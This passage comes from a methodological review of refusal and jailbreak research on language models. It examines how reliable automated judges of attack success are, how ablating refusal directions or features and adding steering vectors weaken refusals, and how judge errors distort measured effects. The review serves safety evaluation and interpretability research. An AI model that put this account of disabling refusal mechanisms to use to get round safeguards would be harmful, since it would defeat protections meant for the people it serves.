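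The ruling on opposite questions could matter a lot for ablations. If the altered Llama-2 models gave harmless substitutes under their default system prompt, whether those answers counted as successful attacks could depend on that ruling.

The source of the requests had an effect of similar size. With the same grader, non-refusal was 15.3 points higher for requests from MaliciousInstruct than for requests from AdvBench, another public test set. After Bin Safi adjusted for the types of harm in each set, the difference was 11.4 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 25.0, so the remaining difference may be due to chance.

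Four volunteers also labelled a total of 188 sampled responses from the two models. Their labels, weighted to represent the full sets, gave compliance rates of 27.1% and 28.2%, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% from Gemini on the same responses. These figures support the graders that found more compliance. But the volunteers used six categories and answered a simpler question, whether the person got what they had asked for. The volunteers agreed with Gemini on less than half of the responses it had called evasive, so many of the contested cases remain unsettled.

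### Missed successes and false alarms

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR), also known as recall, is the share of real successes that the judge counts. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 model responses, each with labels from three people. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, trained for this task, and the others were small general-purpose models with a short grading prompt. Gao's results imply that people considered about 270 of the responses harmful, or 45%, and from this the other figures follow (in percent):

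| Judge | TPR | FPR | ASR on the 596 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97 | 16 | 53 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65 | 13 | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17 | 1 | 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Gao's judges could answer only yes or no, so small models can miss compliance even when the rubric has no category for evasion. However, the test favours the classifier, because the responses came from the set that HarmBench's developers had used to validate it and Gao did not tune the prompts for the other judges.

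Gao also put a single refusal sentence in front of answers that the judges had correctly labeled harmful. This reversed 39% to 88% of the general-purpose models' verdicts but only 0.4% of the classifier's. An ablation could plausibly leave a model's opening apology and remove the rest of the refusal. A judge that bases its verdict on the apology would then miss most of the effect.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It compares four judges with human labels on responses from four models under five kinds of attack, and concludes that the judges do little better than chance. Some of its numbers are inconsistent. It gives the number of human labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, but the two batches, of 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642. It also describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total, when they are 22%. The percentage is probably the error, because the paper also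 notes that responses become rarer as their harm rating rises. Average accuracy is 57% in the text and 53% in a caption.

The main limitation is that people labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. For example, a judge that correctly classified 800 plain refusals and half of 200 doubtful responses would be 90% accurate on all 1,000 but only 50% accurate on the doubtful ones. The design also leaves out every harmful answer that StrongREJECT missed, so it can't show how many successful attacks a judge misses in ordinary use.

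The HarmBench classifier's accuracy varies widely with the responses it is tested on. It was 90% in Gao's test, but for plain harmful requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety* it was as low as 45% on answers from one model and 58% on answers from another. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found 88% accuracy on a set that included refusals. Mu also tested six judges on 330 responses with the refusals removed. The JailbreakBench judge was still 85.5% accurate on these, but people agreed with only 64.7% of the successes it counted.

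Judges are therefore most reliable on plain refusals. This complicates tests of a refusal mechanism, because a successful ablation replaces plain refusals with answers that are harder to judge.

### Types of harm that judges misread

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight judges the same responses from Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B to 520 AdvBench requests. One of the researchers labelled the 1,040 responses to an attack that adds optimised text to the request, and found 48 successes. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama-3, and 14 of those 16 were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news.

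OpenAI's moderation tool wrongly flagged 34 of Llama-3's responses. Of these, 32 contained refusal phrases, mostly in reply to requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool is given only the response, not the request, and a refusal that mentions a bomb can look dangerous on its own. It also has no category for misinformation, which accounted for 23 of the 35 successful attacks it missed across both models.

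These errors can reverse a comparison. The attack succeeded about equally often on Llama-2 and Llama-3 according to the human labels (4.2% and 5.0%), but the HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, and the moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%. In an ablation study, a part of the model that matters mainly for refusing misinformation could seem to have no effect under either judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that accuracy differed between types of harm, so a judge's overall accuracy is not enough to support a claim about one type.

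Human labels don't remove the difficulty entirely, since people may apply a different standard to each type of harm. Wan and colleagues counted instructions for weapons or hacking as successes even if they would not work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly cause harm. This policy is defensible, but it means that a 20% success score for weapons would not measure the same behaviour as a 20% score for misinformation.

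### How judge errors pass into the score

Let α be the true share of requests that get a harmful answer. The judge counts a fraction TPR of these, and it wrongly counts a fraction FPR of the remaining 1 − α. Adding the two gives

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this equation to show that two equally safe models can get different scores from the same judge. The same thing can happen with two versions of one model. Write α₀ for the intact model and α₁ for the ablated one. If the judge has the same error rates on both, subtracting one equation from the other gives

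measured rise = (TPR − FPR) × (α₁ − α₀)

On average, the judge then makes a real effect look smaller but can't create one. With the error rates from Gao's test, a true rise of 60 points would appear as about 49 points under the HarmBench classifier, 31 under Phi-3.5-mini, 10 under Qwen 2.5 7B and 3 under Qwen 2.5 3B. A team using Qwen 2.5 3B might conclude that the part it ablated has nothing to do with refusal.

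If the error rates differ between the two versions, the judge can create an effect. Suppose that α is 0.02 and TPR is 0.9 both before and after an ablation, so the ablation produces no additional harmful answers. But it garbles some of the text, and FPR rises from 0.02 to 0.30:

ASR before = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.038

ASR after = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.312

ASR rises from about 4% to 31%. The general formula, with the subscripts 0 and 1 again standing for the intact and the ablated model, is

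measured rise = (TPR₁ − FPR₁)(α₁ − α₀) + (TPR₁ − TPR₀)α₀ + (FPR₁ − FPR₀)(1 − α₀)

Only the first term depends on a real change in harmful answers. Intact models usually refuse nearly every harmful request, so α₀ is close to 0 and almost the whole increase in FPR is added to the score.

FPR can increase even when the judge stays the same, because it is an average over all the failures and an ablation changes what the failures look like. For example, a judge that wrongly counts 2% of refusals and 58% of garbled answers as successes has an FPR of 2% on a model whose failures are all refusals, but 30% on a model whose failures are half refusals and half garbled text.

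A matched random control may not reveal that the judge is counting garbled text as successful attacks. If ablating random heads leaves the text fluent, the control's attack success rate will stay near 4%, and the false rise to 31% will look specific to the chosen head. The control helps only if it garbles the text about as often as the main ablation does.

### Judges on ablated and steered models

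Few studies compare judges on ablated or steered models, and none appears to measure TPR and FPR separately for the intact and ablated versions of the same model. But the available evidence shows that the false rise in the example above is realistic.

In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) compared two ways of removing a refusal direction at the last layer. In Gemma 2 9B, one method made half the answers collapse into repetition. Llama Guard 3 judged 98.3% of the collapsed answers harmful, while the HarmBench classifier judged 1.7% harmful. The two judges largely agreed on the fluent answers. Based on Llama Guard's verdicts, the attack success rate was 64.8% for the method that caused the collapse and 18.4% for the other. When Dang and Ngo counted collapsed answers as failures, the rates were 15.8% and 17.3%, and the difference was no longer significant.

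Retraining, like ablation, can produce degenerate answers that a judge counts as successful attacks. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) reports that Llama Guard judged 73% of degenerate answers from retrained models unsafe, compared with 16% of their other answers. For one retrained Llama 3.2 3B, tested without any attack, not counting degenerate answers as successes lowered the attack success rate from 19.0% to 0.5%.

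Wan and colleagues provide the widest comparison of judges on both fluent and garbled answers. They removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 and Llama-3 and had all eight judges score the answers. Depending on the judge, ASR ranged from 66.2% to 91.5% for Llama-2 and from 65.8% to 97.1% for Llama-3. Every judge scored the ablation at least 58 points above the attack with optimised text, so removing the direction has a large effect whichever judge is used. Nobody labelled the ablated models' answers by hand, so it is unknown which judge's estimate of the effect's size is most accurate.

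Phrase matching gave some of the lower figures, 76.5% and 83.1%. Its list of 37 refusal phrases includes "never" and "is not", which can easily appear in an answer that complies. Young found a similar weakness in phrase matching across 42 ablated models. When it searched whole answers, it counted 8.4 points more refusals than WildGuard, a classifier that detects refusals, mainly because it matched phrases after the first 100 tokens.

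Young also measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between phrase matching and WildGuard was 0.73 on the original models and 0.40 after ablation. Part of the drop may be an artefact of kappa, which tends to fall when almost all answers belong to one category. Two language-model judges agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.82, although they could share the same errors.

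The most direct human check is in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026). Two people rated 300 answers from the study's experiments without knowing which model or intervention had produced them. For 97 of the answers, the researchers could compare the raters' shared verdict with Llama Guard 3's, and the two matched 94.8% of the time. Llama Guard wrongly counted five answers as harmful and missed no harmful ones. Agreement was good, but 97 answers spread over several conditions are too few to show whether the errors were concentrated in one of them. The result also doesn't contradict Dang and Ngo, because Llama Guard may work well on fluent answers and fail on collapsed ones.

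### Correcting the score

A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true share:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator from 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) presents it in this form and notes that the judge must do better than guessing, meaning its TPR must exceed its FPR.

In the example with garbled text, the correction gives the right answer when it uses the error rates for each version of the model. For the ablated model, it gives (0.312 − 0.30) / (0.9 − 0.30), or 2%, which is the true rate. If the team measured FPR only on the intact model and used that value, 0.02, for both versions, the corrected figure for the ablated model would be (0.312 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02), or 33%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 31%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states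 that researchers can reuse one labelled sample for several models only if the judge's error rates are the same for all of them. An ablation gives good reason to doubt that they are, so each condition, including the random control, needs its own human-labelled sample.

The correction can also be imprecise. Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies every error in the estimates, especially when the two rates are close. If the team estimates the FPR of 0.30 from 100 failures, that estimate alone gives the corrected ASR an interval of about ±15 points. Human verdicts alone on 100 random answers from the ablated model would give an interval of about ±3 points, because so few of the answers are harmful. A judge this poor therefore adds almost nothing to the human labels.

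*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes another estimator that allows for this. It starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's averages on the full set and on the labelled sample. A weight chosen to reduce the variance scales the adjustment, so an uninformative judge has little influence.

If a judge never reports a success, no formula can recover the successes it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in a judge for customer-service agents, and Llama 3.1 8B would have the same problem as a judge of the Gemma responses that Bin Safi collected.

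Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* use a simpler correction, which multiplies ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right. This corrects for false positives but not for missed successes. For Qwen 2.5 3B in Gao's test, it would lower an ASR of 3% to 2.7%, although the true figure was 45%. Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 0.835 in that test. If its error rates stayed the same but only 2% of answers were harmful, it would report an ASR of 17.6%, and only about 11% of its positive verdicts would be right. Multiplying by 0.835 would give 14.7%, about seven times the true share. An ablation study needs to correct scores for both an intact model, which gives very few harmful answers, and an ablated one, which gives many, so a single precision figure isn't enough.

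### What better judging costs

Publishing the number of responses in each category takes no extra work. Most readers would be alerted by a count of 180 evasions and no compliance, which Llama 3.1 8B gave when grading the Gemma responses. Bin Safi also proposes a rule for comparing graders. It flags a grader whose count for a category is at most a third of the second-highest count among competent graders, provided that the second-highest count is at least 10% of all responses. The rule therefore doesn't apply to compliance in an intact model that complies 2% of the time.

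A coherence check takes nearly as little effort. Dang and Ngo treated a long answer as degenerate if a standard compression program could shrink it to less than a fifth of its length, which works because repetitive text compresses well. Such a filter won't catch fluent nonsense. Researchers also have to report how they score the answers it flags. Dang and Ngo counted them as failures, which gave 15.8% for the damaging ablation. Excluding them would have given about 32%, but only for the requests on which the model still worked.

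A model that passes the filter can also still be damaged. In Gemma 2 2B, the same kind of ablation substantially changed 88% of the answers to harmless requests but changed the score on a multiple-choice knowledge test by at most 0.7 points. A multiple-choice test scores only the letter chosen, so it can miss large changes in the model's prose.

Researchers who have kept a model's responses can score them with several judges without generating new ones, though this takes more computing time. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of safety filters, re-scored its stored responses with four judges, which all agreed on the direction of the effect but not on its size. Judges can also agree and be wrong, as they were when nearly unanimous about some kinds of request in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Three of the judges in that paper were right only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other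 judges had misclassified, so a majority vote would not have corrected the errors. Judges built in different ways are more useful together, and a large disagreement between them, like the one over Gemma's collapsed answers, shows which responses people should read.

Human labelling takes the most time of the remedies, but it is manageable for a single ablation. *The Geometry of Refusal: Linear Instability in Safety-Aligned LLMs* (2026), a steering study, used 100 manual labels to choose among three judges and reported a coherence score alongside ASR. Bin Safi told volunteers to expect about 75 minutes for 100 responses. At that rate, two people would need about seven and a half hours in total if each labelled 100 answers from an intact model, 100 from an ablated model and 100 from a random control. They should see the answers in random order, with the condition hidden. The sample also has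 to include answers that the judge rejected, because any successes it missed will be among them. Estimating separate error rates for ten types of harm would take roughly ten times as long, so most teams would have to choose the few types their claim depends on.

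## Whether an intervention works alike across types of harm and refusal

A single ASR or refusal rate averages over many kinds of request, so it can't show whether disabling part of a model affects them all equally. This would be true even with a perfect judge, and real judges err more on some harms than on others. Removing a refusal direction might weaken refusals about hate speech more or less than refusals about crime or self-harm. Models also decline requests that leave out necessary information, such as a request to summarise a missing attachment, and requests for things they can't do, such as phoning a restaurant. A part of the model could matter equally for every type of harm and have no role in these other refusals.

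Recent experiments cover types of harm less well than reasons for refusing. Only two of the intervention studies below compare types of harm directly, and neither computes a direction or circuit for self-harm.

### Eleven categories and their directions

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* makes both comparisons. The researchers sorted requests from four public datasets into 11 categories. Six concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's abilities, covering requests beyond what it can do and requests that treat it as a person. Two more cover requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last comes from XSTest, a dataset for detecting refusals of harmless requests. For each category, the researchers computed a difference in means in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and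 Qwen 7B, using 32 requests the model should decline and 32 harmless ones.

In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Types of harm were closer together: 0.92 for hate speech and crime, 0.86 for hate speech and inappropriate topics, and 0.81 for crime and inappropriate topics. New samples of requests from the same category gave directions with average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise explains little of the difference between categories. (The hate speech figure is somewhat inflated. That category has only about 50 requests, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14.)

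The directions for two categories can have a cosine of 0.5 even if the categories share no part of a refusal mechanism. All the directions except the one from XSTest start from the average of the same pool of harmless requests. If this average and the averages for two categories are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions are 60° apart and their cosine is 0.5. Three unrelated topics could be arranged like this. The cosine of 0.92 for hate speech and crime is well above 0.5 and does suggest something in common, though it may be harm rather than refusal.

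The source of the requests matters too. Two of the categories cover general safety, one drawn from a dataset called WildGuardMix and the other from CoCoNot, which also supplied the four categories about ability and unclear requests. If we treat categories as traits and datasets as methods, the published cosines fit into a small multitrait-multimethod comparison:

| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
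| Safety in both, different datasets | 0.66 |
| Safety and the four other reasons, both from CoCoNot | 0.64 on average |
| Safety from WildGuardMix and the four other reasons from CoCoNot | 0.24 on average |

Different reasons for refusal are about 0.4 more similar when they come from the same dataset, so much of the apparent link probably comes from how CoCoNot's requests are written. But the dataset doesn't explain all the similarity, since CoCoNot's safety direction has cosines of 0.82 to 0.89 with the directions for hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics, which come from a different dataset, SORRY-Bench.

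### Why steering suggested a single mechanism

The researchers next added each direction to the activations and tested the models on 100 requests that they should decline and 100 harmless ones. The unsteered model had refused 50 of each. WildGuard classified each new answer as a refusal or not. At the chosen strength, Gemma refused 92–100% of the requests it should decline and 93–100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers used. They describe steering as a single control knob for refusal.

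A model that refuses nearly everything will have high refusal rates for both the requests it should decline and harmless ones, whatever caused the refusals. In a separate test of several strengths in Gemma, the directions differed most in how often they made the model refuse harmless requests. At a strength of 30, the model refused 91–99% of the requests it should decline and 38–82% of harmless ones. The four directions for ability and unclear requests gave harmless-request refusal rates of 38–40%, and the other seven gave 56–82%. At a strength of 100, the range for harmless requests narrowed to 88–100%. The near-identical trade-off therefore appears mainly when the model refuses almost everything. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect on either rate.

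Even identical curves at every strength would not show that all refusals share one mechanism. Each reason for refusing could have its own route through the network, with all routes ending in the same late layers that produce refusals. Adding a signal to any route would then cause a refusal. Removing a direction tests more directly whether ordinary refusals depend on it.

The wording of the refusals suggested some differences between directions. When the researchers added the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals cited a lack of ability, whereas with the WildGuardMix safety direction they all cited harm. These results come from 25 requests per direction, and the contrast was weaker in Llama.

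### What removal left in place

For the removal test, the researchers took a single direction derived from safety requests and projected it out. They then tested each category on 47 requests that the intact Gemma had refused. The dose equation applies here with refusal in place of ASR. The dose is 0 for the intact model and 1 after removal. The choice of requests fixes the intercept a_g at 100% in Gemma, so the slope b_g is the change in percentage points. The table gives the refusals that remained, in percent, for all of the categories except XSTest, whose test requests the paper describes inconsistently:

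| Type of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B | b_g in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0 | 2 | 11 | −100 |
| Help with crimes | 0 | 11 | 4 | −100 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0 | 4 | 0 | −100 |
| Unqualified advice | 6 | 4 | 2 | −94 |
| General safety, WildGuardMix | 11 | 15 | 2 | −89 |
| General safety, CoCoNot | 15 | 43 | 17 | −85 |
| Incomplete | 34 | 11 | 15 | −66 |
| Indeterminate | 45 | 49 | 28 | −55 |
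| Beyond the model's abilities | 45 | 38 | 28 | −55 |
| Treats the model as a person | 45 | 40 | 47 | −55 |

In Gemma, the intervention clearly works differently across reasons for refusing. With 47 requests, a remaining refusal rate of 45% has a 95% interval from about 31% to 59%, while a rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. Across types of harm, the slopes look equal, but refusal rates for hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics have all fallen as low as they can go, so a weaker dose might reveal differences. Two doses also can't show whether the relation is linear, because a straight line fits any two points.

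The paper puts the rate of remaining refusals in the last four categories at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. All four of Gemma's rates fall in that range, but one of Llama's and three of Qwen's don't. Llama kept 43% of its refusals in one of the safety categories, more than it kept for requests beyond its abilities. Slopes for Llama and Qwen aren't available because the researchers selected the requests by Gemma's behaviour and the table doesn't include the other two models' intact refusal rates.

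The 45% that remained in Gemma may reflect how WildGuard labels responses rather than a second refusal mechanism. A model can't summarise a missing attachment however compliant it becomes, so the right answer is to say that the file is missing, but WildGuard may count that as a refusal. When the researchers compared its labels with those of three people on 450 XSTest responses, it matched 96.3% of the 401 labels on which all three agreed. The disputed responses included requests for clarification and statements of inability followed by partial help, which WildGuard tended to label as refusals. Such responses are normal in the last four categories of the table, though rare in a safety test.

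Removing a safety direction also ended more than half of Gemma's refusals in those four categories. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain this, because removing most of the other category directions changed almost nothing. In a pool of 227 refused requests from all the categories, removing the hate speech direction ended one refusal. Removing the crime direction ended 14%, although the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.92 and adding either one makes Gemma refuse everything. Removing the WildGuardMix direction ended only 1.8%, but removing a direction derived from a curated selection of requests in the same dataset ended 76%. The slopes in the table could therefore be very different for another safety direction.

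This sensitivity also weakens the paper's main evidence for a shared core of refusal. Its summary table says that a direction computed from requests sampled evenly across all 11 categories ended 70–87% of refusals in the three models, but according to the appendix, those figures came from other selections of requests. Directions from evenly sampled requests ended 35–46% of refusals on average, and in Qwen the figure ranged from 17% to 64% depending on which requests the researchers drew.

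### What the sparse features add

The researchers used SAE features to investigate why such different directions have similar effects when added. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on harmless requests the model answered. Adding the average of a category's top ten features again raised refusals of both kinds, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects. So the steering result doesn't depend on using a difference in means.

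They then compared the top 1,000 features for each category, out of 16,384. In the middle layer of the three they examined, any two lists shared between 767 and 977 features, while two random lists would share about 61. They conclude that refusal has a core of reusable features plus a tail of features specific to certain topics or styles. This could explain why adding any of the directions leads to refusal.

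The size of the core is doubtful, because the 893 features reported cannot all appear in all 11 lists at that layer if two of the lists share only 767. The lists may also be too long to be informative. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) reports an average of about 91 active features at a time for an SAE of the same size at the same layer of Gemma. A list of 1,000 probably includes many features that rarely fire, and ties among them could create overlap unrelated to refusal. A shared feature also doesn't necessarily have the same meaning in each list. A language model labelled one feature "missing input" on the combined data but associated it with malware and doxxing when given only requests about crime.

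### Harm compared with other reasons

Khindkar and Povarova tested more selective removal, comparing harmful requests with "self-reference" requests, such as asking Gemma 2 9B to reveal its system prompt. Ablating 250 features associated with harm lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of self-reference requests at 100%. Ablating 250 features associated with self-reference lowered refusals of self-reference requests from 100% to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 95%. Ablating random features made no difference. Because each set of features mainly affected its own type of refusal, these results are better evidence of partly separate mechanisms than any cosine similarity, although each percentage is based on only 10 to 20 requests.

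The second effect depends heavily on how refusal is measured. The phrase-matching classifier behind the figures above measured a 65-point drop in refusals. A language-model judge labelled 65% of the intact model's self-reference answers as refusals and 35% as deflections. After the ablation, it labelled 40% as refusals and 50% as deflections. The share of answers that either refused or deflected fell by only 10 points, so most of the change was in how the model declined.

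Khindkar and Povarova also added the harm direction to ten self-reference requests at several strengths and counted words about danger and illegality. The count rose from a baseline of 2.55 per 100 tokens to 3.95, 7.11, 9.50 and 10.37 as the strength increased from 0.5 to 2. Random directions of equal size gave counts of 1.13 to 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the requests, so the refusal rate alone would not have shown most of this effect.

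The reverse test added the self-reference direction to harmful requests, which raised the count of phrases such as "language model" from 0.21 to 2.75. Khindkar and Povarova describe the harm direction's effect as about ten times as large, but the counts rose by 7.82 for the harm direction and 2.54 for the self-reference direction, a ratio of about three. Relative to baseline, the self-reference direction had the larger effect (13 times against 4). The two counts also use different word lists, so their hits aren't equivalent. The harm direction may well influence wording more strongly, but how much more can't be determined from these counts.

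Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, controlled the topic and phrasing of the requests much more tightly. They wrote 213 sets of four requests. In each set, one request asks about something the model can't know, such as the phone number of an invented person, and another asks for something sensitive about a real target. The other two are minimally edited versions that the model should answer. The researchers computed one direction for each reason for refusal in three chat models and in versions of those models retrained to refuse for both reasons.

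At the layer where the two directions agreed best, their cosines were 0.70 to 0.79. These are higher than most of the cosines between harm and other reasons in the 11-category comparison, which suggests that differences in topic had lowered the cosines there. The equilateral triangle is less of a worry here because each reason has its own controls, but some concern remains because the controls resembled one another more than the refused requests did.

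Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part of length 0.92 to 0.95 and a specific part of length 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths add no new evidence, because the cosine c fixes them:

common part = √((1 + c) / 2)

specific part = √((1 − c) / 2)

Son and colleagues' probes are more informative. A probe trained to recognise safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58–63% on safety refusals, where chance is 50%. They propose that the model first commits to refusing through a shared component and then specifies the reason in later layers. The knowledge probe may instead have partly learned to detect invented names, which don't help it recognise safety refusals.

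Son and colleagues tested how the directions affect behaviour by adding them to requests that the models normally answer. Refusals generally rose, though the size of the increase varied a lot between models. Son and colleagues also ablated attention heads, but they measured the change in an internal signal rather than in refusals. It therefore remains unclear whether both kinds of refusal depend on the shared component. A direct test would be to remove that component and count each kind of refusal separately.

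### Types of harm

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) looked for separate refusal circuits for crime, hate, health advice, legal advice and sexual content. For each type, they selected the 20% of MLP output channels in Llama 3.1 8B with the most influence on refusal. The overlap between two circuits, measured as shared channels divided by all channels in either, averaged 0.571. On average, two circuits therefore shared about 73% of their channels, compared with 20% for random selections. Part of the overlap may come from the method, because the researchers used the same standard refusal and compliance openings for every type of harm.

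They then strengthened refusal by changing only one circuit in the model, and tested the changed model on other types of harm. The table shows the results for the crime circuit, with the numbers of requests inferred from the percentages.

| Requests | Approximate number | Intact refusal | Refusal after change | Rise in points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 180 | 88.3% | 98.3% | 10.0 | 2.04 |
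| Hate | 80 | 76.2% | 95.0% | 18.8 | 1.78 |
| Sexual content | 40 | 67.5% | 97.5% | 30.0 | 2.93 |
| Legal advice | 20 | 65.0% | 100.0% | 35.0 | infinite |
| Health advice | 10 | 50.0% | 90.0% | 40.0 | 2.20 |

In percentage points, the change to the crime circuit affected requests about crime least and requests for health advice most. But the intact model already refused most requests about crime, and the rise for health advice was only four requests out of ten. In log-odds, the effects for crime, hate and health advice are similar. The effect has the same sign for every type of harm, which meets the weakest level of invariance. There are too few data to say whether the slopes are equal.

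A control by Kasliwal and colleagues also limits what the circuits can explain. On a different set of requests, changing the crime circuit raised refusals about crime from 42% to 84%. Applying the same procedure to the least influential channels produced more than half of that increase, raising refusals to 65%. In Gemma 3 4B, changing the least influential channels raised refusals about health advice to 63%, compared with 52% for the supposed circuit, although it also caused many more refusals of harmless requests.

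A model whose refusals depend on one general harm signal should respond similarly whatever the type of harm. Reblitz-Richardson found signs of such a signal in OLMo-3 by copying activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. Copying only the leading 16 directions associated with moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on the model's moral judgement signal but 24% of the effect on its refusal signal. The harm direction alone reproduced 33% of the refusal effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions for moral content reproduced 85% of the refusal effect and the harm direction alone 59%. Refusal in Llama seems to draw on more than a single harm signal, so types of harm could differ more there. The comparison within OLMo-3 is uncertain because the interval reported for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero.

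In another of Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, removing the refusal direction at one layer of OLMo-3 raised refusals from 62 to 78 out of 100 harmful requests. This net rise hid changes in both directions, as 33 requests switched from compliance to refusal and 17 switched from refusal to compliance. None of five random directions changed any decisions. All 17 new "compliances" opened with agreement and then redirected the user, so ASR might not have risen at all. If the two groups of requests involved different types of harm, the intervention would fail even the weakest level of invariance, because its effect would have opposite signs across types. Testing this would require a breakdown by type of harm.

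### One factor in behaviour does not mean one mechanism

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, studied the question without an intervention. They sent 315 harmful requests covering 18 types of harm, each in ten languages, to 61 configurations of commercial models. Every configuration answered each request ten times, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers. The researchers then used exploratory factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations among many scores.

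Their data suited the method well. The Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin (KMO) measure, which approaches 1 when correlations reflect widely shared factors, was 0.942. The first eigenvalue, which reflects how much variation the strongest factor explains, was 7.37 times the second. They conclude that models refuse different harms "primarily through a shared mechanism" and cite the single refusal direction as independent validation.

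The correlations run over models, so the factor describes differences between models. Countries with good hospitals tend to have good roads because wealth pays for both, and nobody infers that the same department builds them. Similarly, a company that puts more effort into safety training may improve every type of refusal, even if each type has its own circuit. Suppose that each of the 18 types of harm has one score and that every pair of scores has the same correlation r. Then

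first eigenvalue / second eigenvalue = (1 + 17r) / (1 − r)

A correlation of only 0.26 gives a ratio of about 7.4, so a modest common cause could produce a dominant factor across 18 separate circuits. With more scores, an even smaller correlation would be enough.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 61, because the 61 configurations are 16 models at up to four settings of randomness, and the settings barely changed a model's estimated safety. Up to 28% of the answers from Grok configurations were unsafe, while no other family exceeded 12%. One family that is weaker on every measure can produce much of a first factor by itself. In a second dataset, KMO was 0.897 and the eigenvalue ratio was 3.31, just above the researchers' cut-off of 3, and they call that result borderline.

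The single direction doesn't validate the factor either. Arditi and colleagues tested whether removing a direction stops refusal within a model, while Zhang and colleagues tested whether models that are safer on one harm are safer on others. Either could be true without the other. If companies had different policies on legal advice and sexual content, a factor analysis might find two factors even if every model refused through one direction. A single factor also doesn't guarantee invariance across groups of requests. Zhang and colleagues found requests that were unexpectedly hard for models in particular languages, especially requests about physical harms such as theft and weapons.

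Counting directions inside a model has the same limitation, as the concept cones showed. Suppose that the direction for each category c is the sum of one refusal component g, common to all the categories, and a topic component t_c:

r_c = g + t_c

If the components are all equally long and at right angles to one another, any two categories' directions have a cosine of 0.5. There would be 11 distinct directions even though there was only one refusal mechanism. Researchers could test for this by estimating g from some of the categories, removing it at several strengths, and measuring refusal in the remaining categories. They would need more requests than the studies above used. The difference between two rates near 50% has an interval of about ±20 points with 47 requests per category, and about ±10 with 200.

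## Steering vectors that have nothing to do with refusal

ASR can distinguish a refusal mechanism from the rest of a model only if it stays low when researchers intervene on something else. Checking this is a test of discriminant validity. Steering vectors are convenient for the test because researchers have built many for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) without meaning to affect refusal.

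### Nine vectors in six models

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested nine such vectors in Llama-2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Each vector comes from multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows a trait and the other shows its opposite. The researchers ran the model on both answers, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences. They added the vector at one layer, scaled by a multiplier between -1.5 and 1.5, where negative values steer away from the trait. The models then answered the 100 harmful JailbreakBench requests, both as written and inside two simple jailbreak templates.

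GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible, and the researchers left incomprehensible answers out of the ASR. The exclusion hardly matters, because such answers made up less than 5% of almost every set.

The paper's opening example is Qwen 14B, whose ASR was 4% without steering, 42% when steered towards "self-awareness", and 80% when the researchers also used a jailbreak template. The rise to 42% is not typical, as Li and colleagues describe the shifts without a template as usually under 15 points, and the average absolute shift for Qwen 14B was 3.3 points. In a follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered the same model towards self-awareness at the same layer, and ASR rose by only 8.1 points at a multiplier of 1.5. They used a different judge, StrongREJECT, which may explain part of the difference.

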